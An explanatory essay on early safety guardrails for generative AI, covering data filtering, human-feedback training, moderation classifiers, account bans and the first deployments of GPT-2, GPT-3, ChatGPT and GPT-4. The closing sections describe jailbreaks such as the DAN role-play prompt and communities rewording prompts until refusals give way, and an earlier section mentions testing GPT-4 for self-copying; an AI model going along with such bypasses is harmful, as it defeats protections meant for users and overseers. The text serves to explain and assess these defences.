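# Early safety guardrails on generative AI and whether they can keep pace with deployment

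## What is a guardrail, and what would it mean for guardrails to keep pace?

A guardrail, also called a safeguard, is a technical or product measure that limits what a generative AI system says or does. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request. The best known are chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Developers add guardrails so that these systems decline to help with weapons or fraud, avoid abuse, and stick to the job a business has given them. Almost a billion people now use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. People have long disputed whether guardrails can keep up with products that reach the public so fast.

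*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail narrowly, as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and decides whether and how to act on them, which places it between the user and the model. In common use, the term covers everything from choosing training text to banning accounts. The broader sense is better suited to a question about pace, because developers shift work from one kind of measure to another, and counting only filters would miss those shifts.

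### From text prediction to a product

A large language model starts out as a program for predicting text. Developers collect a huge number of documents, many of them from the internet, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by lowering the average of −log P(next token | tokens so far). To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

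That formula has no term for truth or harm. If a document opens with a racist rant, the rant will probably continue, so a model that predicted a switch to polite text would score worse in training.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, had five models of the time write 25 continuations of each, and scored the results with Perspective, a commercial classifier for abusive language. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones. The toxicity probably came from the training text, in which the researchers found a significant amount of abuse. Banning a list of words reduced the rate for GPT-2, an earlier model, only from 48% to 43% on the harmless openings, while further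 training on clean text reduced it to 23%.

These are old models, and nobody now sells a model in that raw state. After the prediction stage, developers carry out post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. The developer then builds a product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Deployment means making the model available, either in the developer's own product or through a connection that other companies use to build theirs.

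### One request on its way through

Suppose a hardware shop's website has a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, and a visitor asks it how to open a lock without the key. She may or may not be locked out of her own shed.

The earliest guardrail is applied months before anyone uses the model, when the developer chooses the training documents. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can reveal little about it to anyone. But developers filter documents without knowing who will use the model or why, so removing every lock-picking manual would deprive locksmiths as well as burglars. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. It adds that it is hard to be sure of having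 found every harmful document in such large collections. Filtering is attractive because it is durable, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a safeguard that resists tampering in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

Safety training also happens before the visitor arrives, though it takes effect only when she asks her question. The model can use her messages, the shop's instructions and any document she attaches, which is far more context than a data filter has. A sensible answer might be general advice plus the number of a locksmith. But the model can't check who she is, and its developers can't specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to get it in every situation, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues also stress. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published account of its current flagship model, OpenAI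 ran its main tests of harmful answers without the product's other safeguards, to see how the trained model behaves alone.

The shop is the operator, the business that runs the product. It can direct the chatbot through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. The shop might write that the chatbot should discuss only its goods and opening hours. OpenAI trains its models to rank such instructions above the user's. The shop knows its own business better than the developer does, but it wrote the instructions without knowing what this visitor would ask. The model also receives them as text, like the visitor's messages, so how reliably it follows them depends on its training. An operator can be stricter and let visitors choose only from a limited set of prompts, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suggests to businesses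 that build on them.

Classifiers are separate models placed around the main model that score text for prohibited content and can block it. An input classifier scores the visitor's message before the model answers. It can stop a plainly harmful request early, but it can't take the answer into account, and a message that looks innocent alone may look harmful when read with the four before it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal standard for such defences, therefore recommends that filters also read the conversation history. It advises against relying on text filters alone, because indirect phrasing often gets past them.

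An output classifier scores the model's answer as it is generated, so it can catch a dangerous reply to an ordinary-looking question. But if it is given only the answer, it may lack the context needed to interpret it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that scores each reply together with the request, and testers then found serious vulnerabilities at about half the earlier rate. Some newer classifiers use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, instead of the text.

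When a classifier flags a request, the result doesn't have to be a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier suspects spam or malware, and it stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

All of this concerns a single conversation, but some misuse appears only across many, such as an automated propaganda campaign in which no one message looks wrong. To find it, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries account by account. It can respond with a warning or a ban, and Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A ban often comes after the model has answered. In the shop's case, it may also be hard to ban the right person, because the developer deals with the shop and can single out an individual visitor much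 better if the shop passes on an identifier for her. Account history can also affect the other layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more cautious refusal boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

Most of these measures are part of the product rather than the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home gets a model trained on filtered data and given safety training, but they can often undo the safety training, and they run the model without the classifiers or the account team.

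### Two errors and one threshold

Each of these guardrails can let a harmful answer through or refuse a harmless request, such as one from a woman who really is locked out of her shed. The second failure is called a false refusal, and safety training can cause it even without a classifier. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the answers in safety-training data into a refusal statement and an explanation, and finds that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

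A classifier makes the trade-off between missing harmful text and flagging harmless text explicit, because it returns a score and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, Anderson describes sending a question about secretly poisoning someone to OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a free classifier for developers who build on the company's models. The endpoint scored the question 0.58 for violence, meaning roughly a 58% chance that the text was violent, and did not flag it, so the threshold was somewhere above 0.58. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught her question, but also every harmless text that scored between 0.5 and the old threshold, which might include crime fiction and toxicology homework. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless texts but misses more harmful ones. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap,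 no threshold eliminates both errors.

The false alarms are also uneven, because Perspective and similar tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity. Gehman and colleagues noted this problem with Perspective, which they used in their own study.

A developer can build a better classifier, one with less overlap. Anthropic's first system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and needed 23.7% more computing. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In their trials, they set the threshold to produce a refusal rate they were willing to accept, 0.1% on a collection of user chats. One of their designs starts with a lightweight classifier, which passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. A false alarm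 at the first stage uses a little more computing but refuses nobody, so the threshold there can be low. These are the company's own figures, and the rates on real traffic include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

Bans involve the same two errors. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but that rate is weak evidence of how many unappealed bans were mistaken.

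### Many tries, many layers

Even a false-refusal rate of 0.1% means a million wrong refusals per billion harmless messages. When harmful requests are rare, most of the messages a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a billion messages, it flags 90,000 harmful ones and about a million harmless ones, so roughly eleven flags in twelve are mistakes.

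For harmful answers, the key number is how many attempts one person can make. If a single attempt gets past the guardrails with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and 99.4% in a hundred. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests against persistent automated attackers, counting the model as successful at *n* attempts only if it resisted all *n*. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get through about half the time in ten attempts, which corresponds to a chance of only 6.7% per attempt if the attempts are independent.

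Real tries are not independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. But if 5% of requests always get through and the other 95% never do, repeating a blocked request a hundred times achieves nothing, even though the average success rate per try is still 5%. A developer can therefore learn rather little from a single-try success rate until someone has measured how repetition changes it.

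The standard reply is to stack guardrails, which security engineers call defence in depth. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose 5% of harmful requests come in some unusual form that all three layers miss, and the layers fail independently on everything else. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the stack now misses about 5%, fifty times as much.

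Bengio and colleagues compare layered guardrails to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. Whether the holes line up has to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers on internal activations and classifiers on text seem to pick up partly different signals, so one may catch what the other misses. But attackers can look for the holes on purpose, and research that Bengio and colleagues cite shows that an attack designed to break each layer can defeat even several layers.

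### Keeping pace with what?

Calls for safeguards to "keep pace" are common. Bengio and colleagues close with one, and OpenAI nearly does in its account of preparing Astra. Both mean keeping pace with the capability of the models. People who worry about rushed releases or slow legislatures mean something else, so there are three comparisons to separate.

To keep pace with model capability, guardrails have to stop the expected harm from misuse from rising. That harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that get through, times the harm each success does. If a new model makes each success ten times as damaging, or ten times as many people try, the share that get through has to fall to a tenth to keep expected harm the same. So guardrails can improve every year while expected harm still rises. A guardrail failure in GPT-3 might have produced a paragraph of abuse. By OpenAI's own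 assessment, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A failure rate that was tolerable for GPT-3 could therefore be dangerously high for Astra.

Whether testing keeps pace with releases depends on how many days testers get with a model before the public does and how soon the next model replaces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens in use, so extra days of testing provide less assurance than one would hope. A developer can help testing keep pace by slowing down, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened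 and tested the protections.

The remaining comparison is between the date binding rules take effect and the date mass use began. It excludes voluntary commitments, however good they are. The claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it is known as the pacing problem. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. A short gap between the two dates is therefore not a success in itself. A prompt law could require tests that measure the wrong thing, and a company could double its testing time without any legal duty to do so.

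## What guardrails did the first products have?

The first guardrail on OpenAI's GPT models was a delayed release. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a small version with 124 million. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it worried that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and the full model nine months after the first release.

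*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay in releasing GPT-2 as a way to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt to large language models. But the delay didn't change the model itself. Once someone had downloaded GPT-2, it would continue any text they gave it, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. OpenAI went ahead with the two largest versions partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse so far, and it also cited the good uses it had seen and what it had learned from outside partners. The evidence on misuse was fairly weak, since people had only had the weaker versions, and only for a few months.

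Staged release was controversial at the time, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend it. According to the paper, serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so nine months was a defensible choice. The paper also describes a staged release that went wrong. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the parameters later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

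### Vetting the customers

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters. In June 2020 it began selling access through an API, which lets a developer's software send text to the model and get text back. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* reported that this would give the company more oversight of who was using the technology and why. OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It said it was starting with a private beta because it couldn't anticipate all the consequences.

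VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reports that OpenAI admitted only customers it judged to be qualified to the API beta, while the rest joined a waitlist. The first names on that list came from OpenAI's own employees, so the early users were disproportionately people the company already knew. They were probably better behaved than the general public, so a beta with few problems would have been poor evidence of how a wide release would go.

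OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the other controls. Staff reviewed what each developer planned to build. Quotas limited how much text a customer could generate, and rate limits controlled how quickly. OpenAI also capped the length of each output, because past propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. When it lifted the cap for a few customers in a trial, this made little difference to how often they broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts that spread or boost misleading content might be the bigger danger.

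That was one of several wrong guesses. OpenAI had expected political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model, and had built its rules and detection around those threats. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but many of them wanted something else, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. It was slower to act where it had no clear policy. It also conceded that it could have filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data more aggressively, but hadn't because it had thought of the model as an internal research project.

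Reviewing applications can show that a developer is building a recipe app, but not what the app's users will type. GPT-3 also produced too much text for people to read it all, so any check on the text itself had to be automatic. By March 2021, GPT-3 was running in more than 300 apps and producing 4.5 billion words a day, or about 52,000 a second, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

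OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible. It still reviewed applications before they went live, and it offered developers a free content filter. It also published a list of banned content, including hate, self-harm, political campaigning and malware. OpenAI said it banned all adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that the ban would last until the filter improved. This meant refusing many acceptable uses in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

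The other companies selling language models at the time held similar views. In June 2022 Cohere, AI21 Labs and OpenAI issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), which recommended rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring for unusual activity. It also warned that in some cases no amount of prevention can eliminate the potential for unintended harm.

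### Teaching the model to follow instructions

These controls did not change GPT-3 itself, which still worked by continuing text. The most likely continuation of a request is not always a reply to it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead.

The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 to do what users ask. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did write the frog story. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became the main way of shaping how ChatGPT and GPT-4 behave.

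The team first hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, to write demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from the labellers and others from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. The team then trained GPT-3 to predict the labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts, much as the model had earlier learned to predict web pages.

Writing good answers is slow, and ranking answers that already exist is quicker. So for about 33,000 prompts the team had models generate between four and nine answers each, and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a smaller language model with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training tries to reduce the quantity

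loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeller would prefer y_w.

In the frog example, the labeller prefers the story to the list of assignments. Early in training, the reward model might score the story 0.1 and the assignments 0.9 (all scores here are invented). The difference is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and σ(−0.8) is 0.31, so the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 31%. The loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the story's score relative to the other. If the scores end up at 1.2 for the story and −0.8 for the assignments, the difference is 2.0, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding 5 to both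 scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference. The team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

In the last step, the model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself, this process would probably go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, so there will be strange answers that it overrates, and the language model will tend to find them. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that the demonstrations had produced:

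reward = r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

The fraction is the new model's probability of giving answer y divided by the starting model's. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. If β is 0.1, for example, an answer that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, and nets 1.7. A strange answer that the reward model overrates at 2.2, and that has become 1,000 times as likely, loses 0.69 and nets 1.51, so it now ranks below the first answer.

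Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When a task was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, though that leaves out the cost of the labellers. OpenAI also found that developers overwhelmingly preferred the new models. That matters for the question of pace, because a company has a strong incentive to quickly release an improvement that its customers want anyway.

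But InstructGPT was a weak guardrail. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked to be toxic, it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that in most cases they follow the user's instruction, even when that could cause real-world harm. This was predictable, since labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training. They did so because deciding when a model should refuse raised design questions that the team left for later. The same method can reward refusals, and the team said it planned to use it for that.

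What the model learns this way depends on the labellers who do the ranking. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted their choices about 72% of the time, so it was roughly as accurate as another labeller would have been. The team did not claim that these were the right people to consult. It also asked them at first to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text.

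### The Moderation endpoint

In August 2022 OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint, the classifier to which Anderson sent her question about poisoning. OpenAI offered it free for checking text from its own API, but not text from other companies' models (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). It covered sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The underlying model had a fifth category, harassment, which OpenAI held back to improve it.

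The accompanying paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is mostly about how hard it is to get good training examples. The team defined eight categories on which the classifier would score each text: the five broad ones and three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). They also specified what did not count, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to discuss it. When instructions were vague, labellers fell back on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels gave the classifier conflicting examples. So the team met with them regularly to go through doubtful cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

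Some kinds of harmful prompt were also rare. In a sample of real prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would include about four of the first kind and two of the second, far too few to train a classifier on. Rarity also made it hard to check the labellers, because someone who marked every prompt as free of hateful threats without reading any would be right 99.98% of the time. The team therefore audited a separate sample for each category, with ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had given a more than 50% chance of being undesired.

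To find more of the rare cases, the team used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The team ran the classifier on a large batch of real prompts. It then selected some at random to keep the collection representative, some with high scores because they were probably harmful, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a human label would improve it most. This method found up to 22 times more undesired examples than random sampling, and it improved the classifier's performance on rare categories by up to a factor of ten. The team had so little data on self-harm and graphic violence that it used GPT-3 to write the initial examples.

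An early version of the classifier was highly confident that the phrase "black women." was hateful. It had apparently learned to associate certain groups with hate because so many of the hateful texts in its training data mentioned them. To correct this, Markov and colleagues generated 69,000 sentences from templates. One template described its subject as selfish or narrow-minded, which was hateful if the subject was a group of people but not if it was something like a blanket. The classifier then had to use both the subject and the description. Its average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that reflects both the share of flagged texts that are hateful and the share of hateful texts that are flagged. A perfect classifier would score 1, while a random one would score about the same as the share of hateful texts in the test, so 0.551 is better than it looks. Still,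 a developer who relied on such a filter alone would have missed hateful text, blocked harmless text, or both.

A classifier of this kind cannot determine a sentence's purpose. A threat to kill someone counts as violence under the team's definitions, but it might be a line in a novel. The team acknowledges in its paper that what people find undesirable varies with the use, the users and the region, and that some of its definitions follow US law.

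### Who read the worst of it

Somebody has to read hateful and violent text before a classifier can learn to recognize it. In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported that workers in Kenya had done some of that reading for OpenAI. The company had sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to an outsourcing firm there, starting in November 2021, the month it dropped the GPT-3 waitlist. Some of the snippets described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail, according to an extract of the investigation in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*.

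The firm was Sama, a San Francisco company that presents itself as "ethical AI". It paid the labellers between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that workers in Kenya had helped develop a tool that tags problematic content. Some of the workers told TIME that the work had traumatized them.

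The joint statement of June 2022, published seven months after the first snippets went to Kenya, asked companies to treat all labour in the supply chain with respect and to make sure that labellers can opt out of a task. OpenAI's later account of GPT-4 describes market wages, mandatory breaks, blurred material and wellness surveys for its labellers. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't establish what conditions were like at Sama.

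OpenAI also began using models for some of this work. In August 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the company was using GPT-4 to apply its content policy. Staff gave the model the policy, compared its decisions with their own on a small sample, asked it to explain its mistakes and then reworded the policy. GPT-4 did better than moderators with light training and worse than experienced ones. Lilian Weng, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the process cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. That saving could matter more than a few points of accuracy for guardrails that have to keep up with new products, as long as people still check the results.

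### ChatGPT on its first day

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT. OpenAI built it on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. As with InstructGPT, it used ranked answers to train a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning, but this time the data were conversations. Trainers chatted with the model, and OpenAI then picked one of its messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. Unlike with InstructGPT, OpenAI also tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests.

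ChatGPT launched with two main guardrails, its training and the Moderation endpoint, which OpenAI used to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Most of the older controls were gone or no longer applied. There was no waitlist, and the review of developers' applications didn't apply because ChatGPT was OpenAI's own application and the public could ask it anything.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted OpenAI's acknowledgement that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions or show bias, and that it expected the Moderation endpoint to produce false positives and false negatives "for now". OpenAI also listed several other limitations that bear on safety. ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording, so it might claim not to know the answer to a question and then answer correctly when someone rephrased it. OpenAI's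 example concerned ordinary questions, but a model with this weakness may well refuse a harmful request in one form and grant it in another. When a request was ambiguous, ChatGPT usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking, so it could misjudge whether to help.

The company also explained why training could not simply remove the false answers. During reinforcement learning, the company had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because a trainer writes them from his or her own knowledge, while the best answer for the model to give depends on the model's.

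Within days, users were posting answers that ChatGPT was not supposed to give.

### Judging answers by written rules

In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which described a different way of training a model to be harmless. InstructGPT's standard for a good answer was implicit in tens of thousands of rankings, so nobody could read it directly. Anthropic wrote down a short list of principles, which it called a constitution, and had a model judge answers against them. No person labelled any answer as harmful, though other parts of training still used human feedback.

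Anthropic wanted this for several reasons. Its earlier harmless assistant tended to be evasive, and the company wanted a model that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. It also hoped that using AI systems to supervise others would let it expand supervision without needing proportionally more people. A written list also shows outsiders what a company is aiming for. When the company changes its mind about what counts as harmful, it can rewrite the list instead of paying people to rank thousands of answers again.

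That last advantage most directly affects whether guardrails can keep pace with deployment. If a new kind of misuse appears, a developer who depends on labellers has to write instructions, train the labellers, collect rankings and audit them before retraining can start. A developer who uses a constitution can add a rule and start retraining much sooner. The method also spares people from reading some of the worst material. But people still have to choose the principles, and a model has to interpret them. Markov and colleagues found that human labellers applied vague instructions inconsistently, and there is no obvious reason why vague principles wouldn't also cause problems for a model. The model might at least apply them consistently, but that helps only if it has interpreted them correctly.

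OpenAI took a related step with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), even after training on human feedback, the model might still give advice on committing crimes or refuse innocent requests. An early version refused to say where to buy cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributed these problems to gaps in its instructions to labellers.

OpenAI's remedy was the rule-based reward model, a copy of GPT-4 used as a classifier. It received an answer, usually with the prompt, and a rubric written by a person. It then labeled the answer with a category from the rubric, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a reply containing forbidden content, or a safe reply that wasn't a refusal. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used these labels to add to GPT-4's ordinary reward when it properly refused harmful requests or didn't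 refuse requests known to be safe.

OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that resembled them as closely as possible, and used the rule-based reward models to train GPT-4 not to refuse those. This addresses the problem of the woman locked out of her shed. A model that has seen only harmful requests about locks may learn to refuse any request that mentions a lock, so it also needs harmless examples to learn the difference. The finished model answered the question about cigarettes after noting that smoking is bad for you.

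### GPT-4's other protections, and their limits

In August 2022, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4, which means acting as attackers and trying to get harmful behaviour out of the model. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI used their findings to fix faults in the model. For example, when an expert got it to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, OpenAI collected extra training data to make it refuse that kind of request.

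The experts could test for only some risks. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that already worried universities and AI companies. One group of testers, the Alignment Research Center, found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help. But it had tested earlier versions, without permission to train them further, and the version OpenAI released had improved on some of their relevant weaknesses.

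OpenAI also filtered the training data this time, but it described removing only inappropriate erotic text, which it found with classifiers and a list of words. It kept classifiers and human reviewers in place for the finished model, and the reviewers could warn, suspend or ban people who repeatedly broke the rules.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on challenging prompts meant to draw out unsafe or sensitive answers. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, and followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. Given the sentence openings in *RealToxicityPrompts*, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These rates are not comparable with the much higher ones that Gehman and colleagues found for GPT-3, because that study counted an opening if even one of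 its continuations was toxic.

OpenAI produced these figures by testing its own product on prompts it chose, and it didn't publish enough for outsiders to check them. Even if the figures are accurate, an 82% cut would be cancelled out if people made about 5.6 times as many harmful requests. The figures also don't show how well GPT-4 resisted someone who kept rewording a request until it worked.

In the system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that its mitigations "are limited and remain brittle in some cases". It had paid labellers to try to get around the model's training and had trained on the results, which made the model more robust but did not end jailbreaks. It had designed and tested the protections mostly in English and from an American point of view, and expected errors elsewhere. Refusals did not address stereotypes in answers to harmless questions. OpenAI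 also noted that this kind of training changes how a model behaves but does not remove its underlying ability to produce harmful content, so preventing such content depends on the training holding. To illustrate, it included examples of jailbreaks that worked on the version it was launching.

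## What happened when the public began to use them?

Problems began before ChatGPT. In December 2019 Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. The game first ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly, and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. Latitude had its own guardrail, an optional "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the text that passed the filter relied on analogy and euphemism.

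From the game's first months, players also reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. The companies took firm action only in April 2021, sixteen months after the launch and nine months after GPT-3 arrived in the game. OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had shown some players producing such stories on purpose, and that it had demanded immediate action. Latitude's account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs slightly, saying that Latitude learned of the stories and started the conversation with OpenAI.

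On 26 April Latitude began testing a new filter, and Utah Business reports that the company didn't tell players. They soon noticed, and some complained to Wired that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. The system banned accounts automatically, sometimes by mistake, and staff reviewed private stories. The model still wrote forbidden material, and some players lost their accounts over passages it had written. Latitude later admitted that the stories it had used to adapt the model to the game contained unsafe text, and said that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe text too.

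Latitude blamed time pressure, saying it had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which ruled out the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It stopped reading private stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes a compromise the companies reached that month, in which Latitude's own models would answer any player request that triggered OpenAI's filter. Players got fewer false alarms but slower replies. The change also kept the disputed text off OpenAI's models, though Latitude's models might still produce it.

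AI Dungeon now leaves private play unmoderated and limits the model instead. The game generates several possible replies and delivers one that passes the filter. A false alarm, which might once have led to a ban, now usually has no effect on the player.

### ChatGPT and the patch cycle

ChatGPT launched with safety training and the Moderation endpoint, but a popular way to bypass them appeared within weeks. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to Walker, a 22-year-old student who posted a role-play prompt on Reddit in December 2022. When playing a character called DAN, ChatGPT gave opinions on Hitler that it would normally have withheld, blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and answered a question about torture.

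Within days, some users found that the DAN prompt no longer worked. They reworded it until it did and published the results as numbered versions, reaching the fifth by February 2023. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating the model weekly.

Other bypasses went through the same cycle. Someone found one and posted it, others copied it, the company updated the model, and users looked for a variant. Alex Albert, a computer science student, ran a website where visitors could submit jailbreaks, try them and vote on how well they worked, and his newsletter had several thousand followers (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). So one person could supply jailbreaks to thousands who would never have found one themselves. OpenAI could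 also read the website, and it said that it learned from how people used its models.

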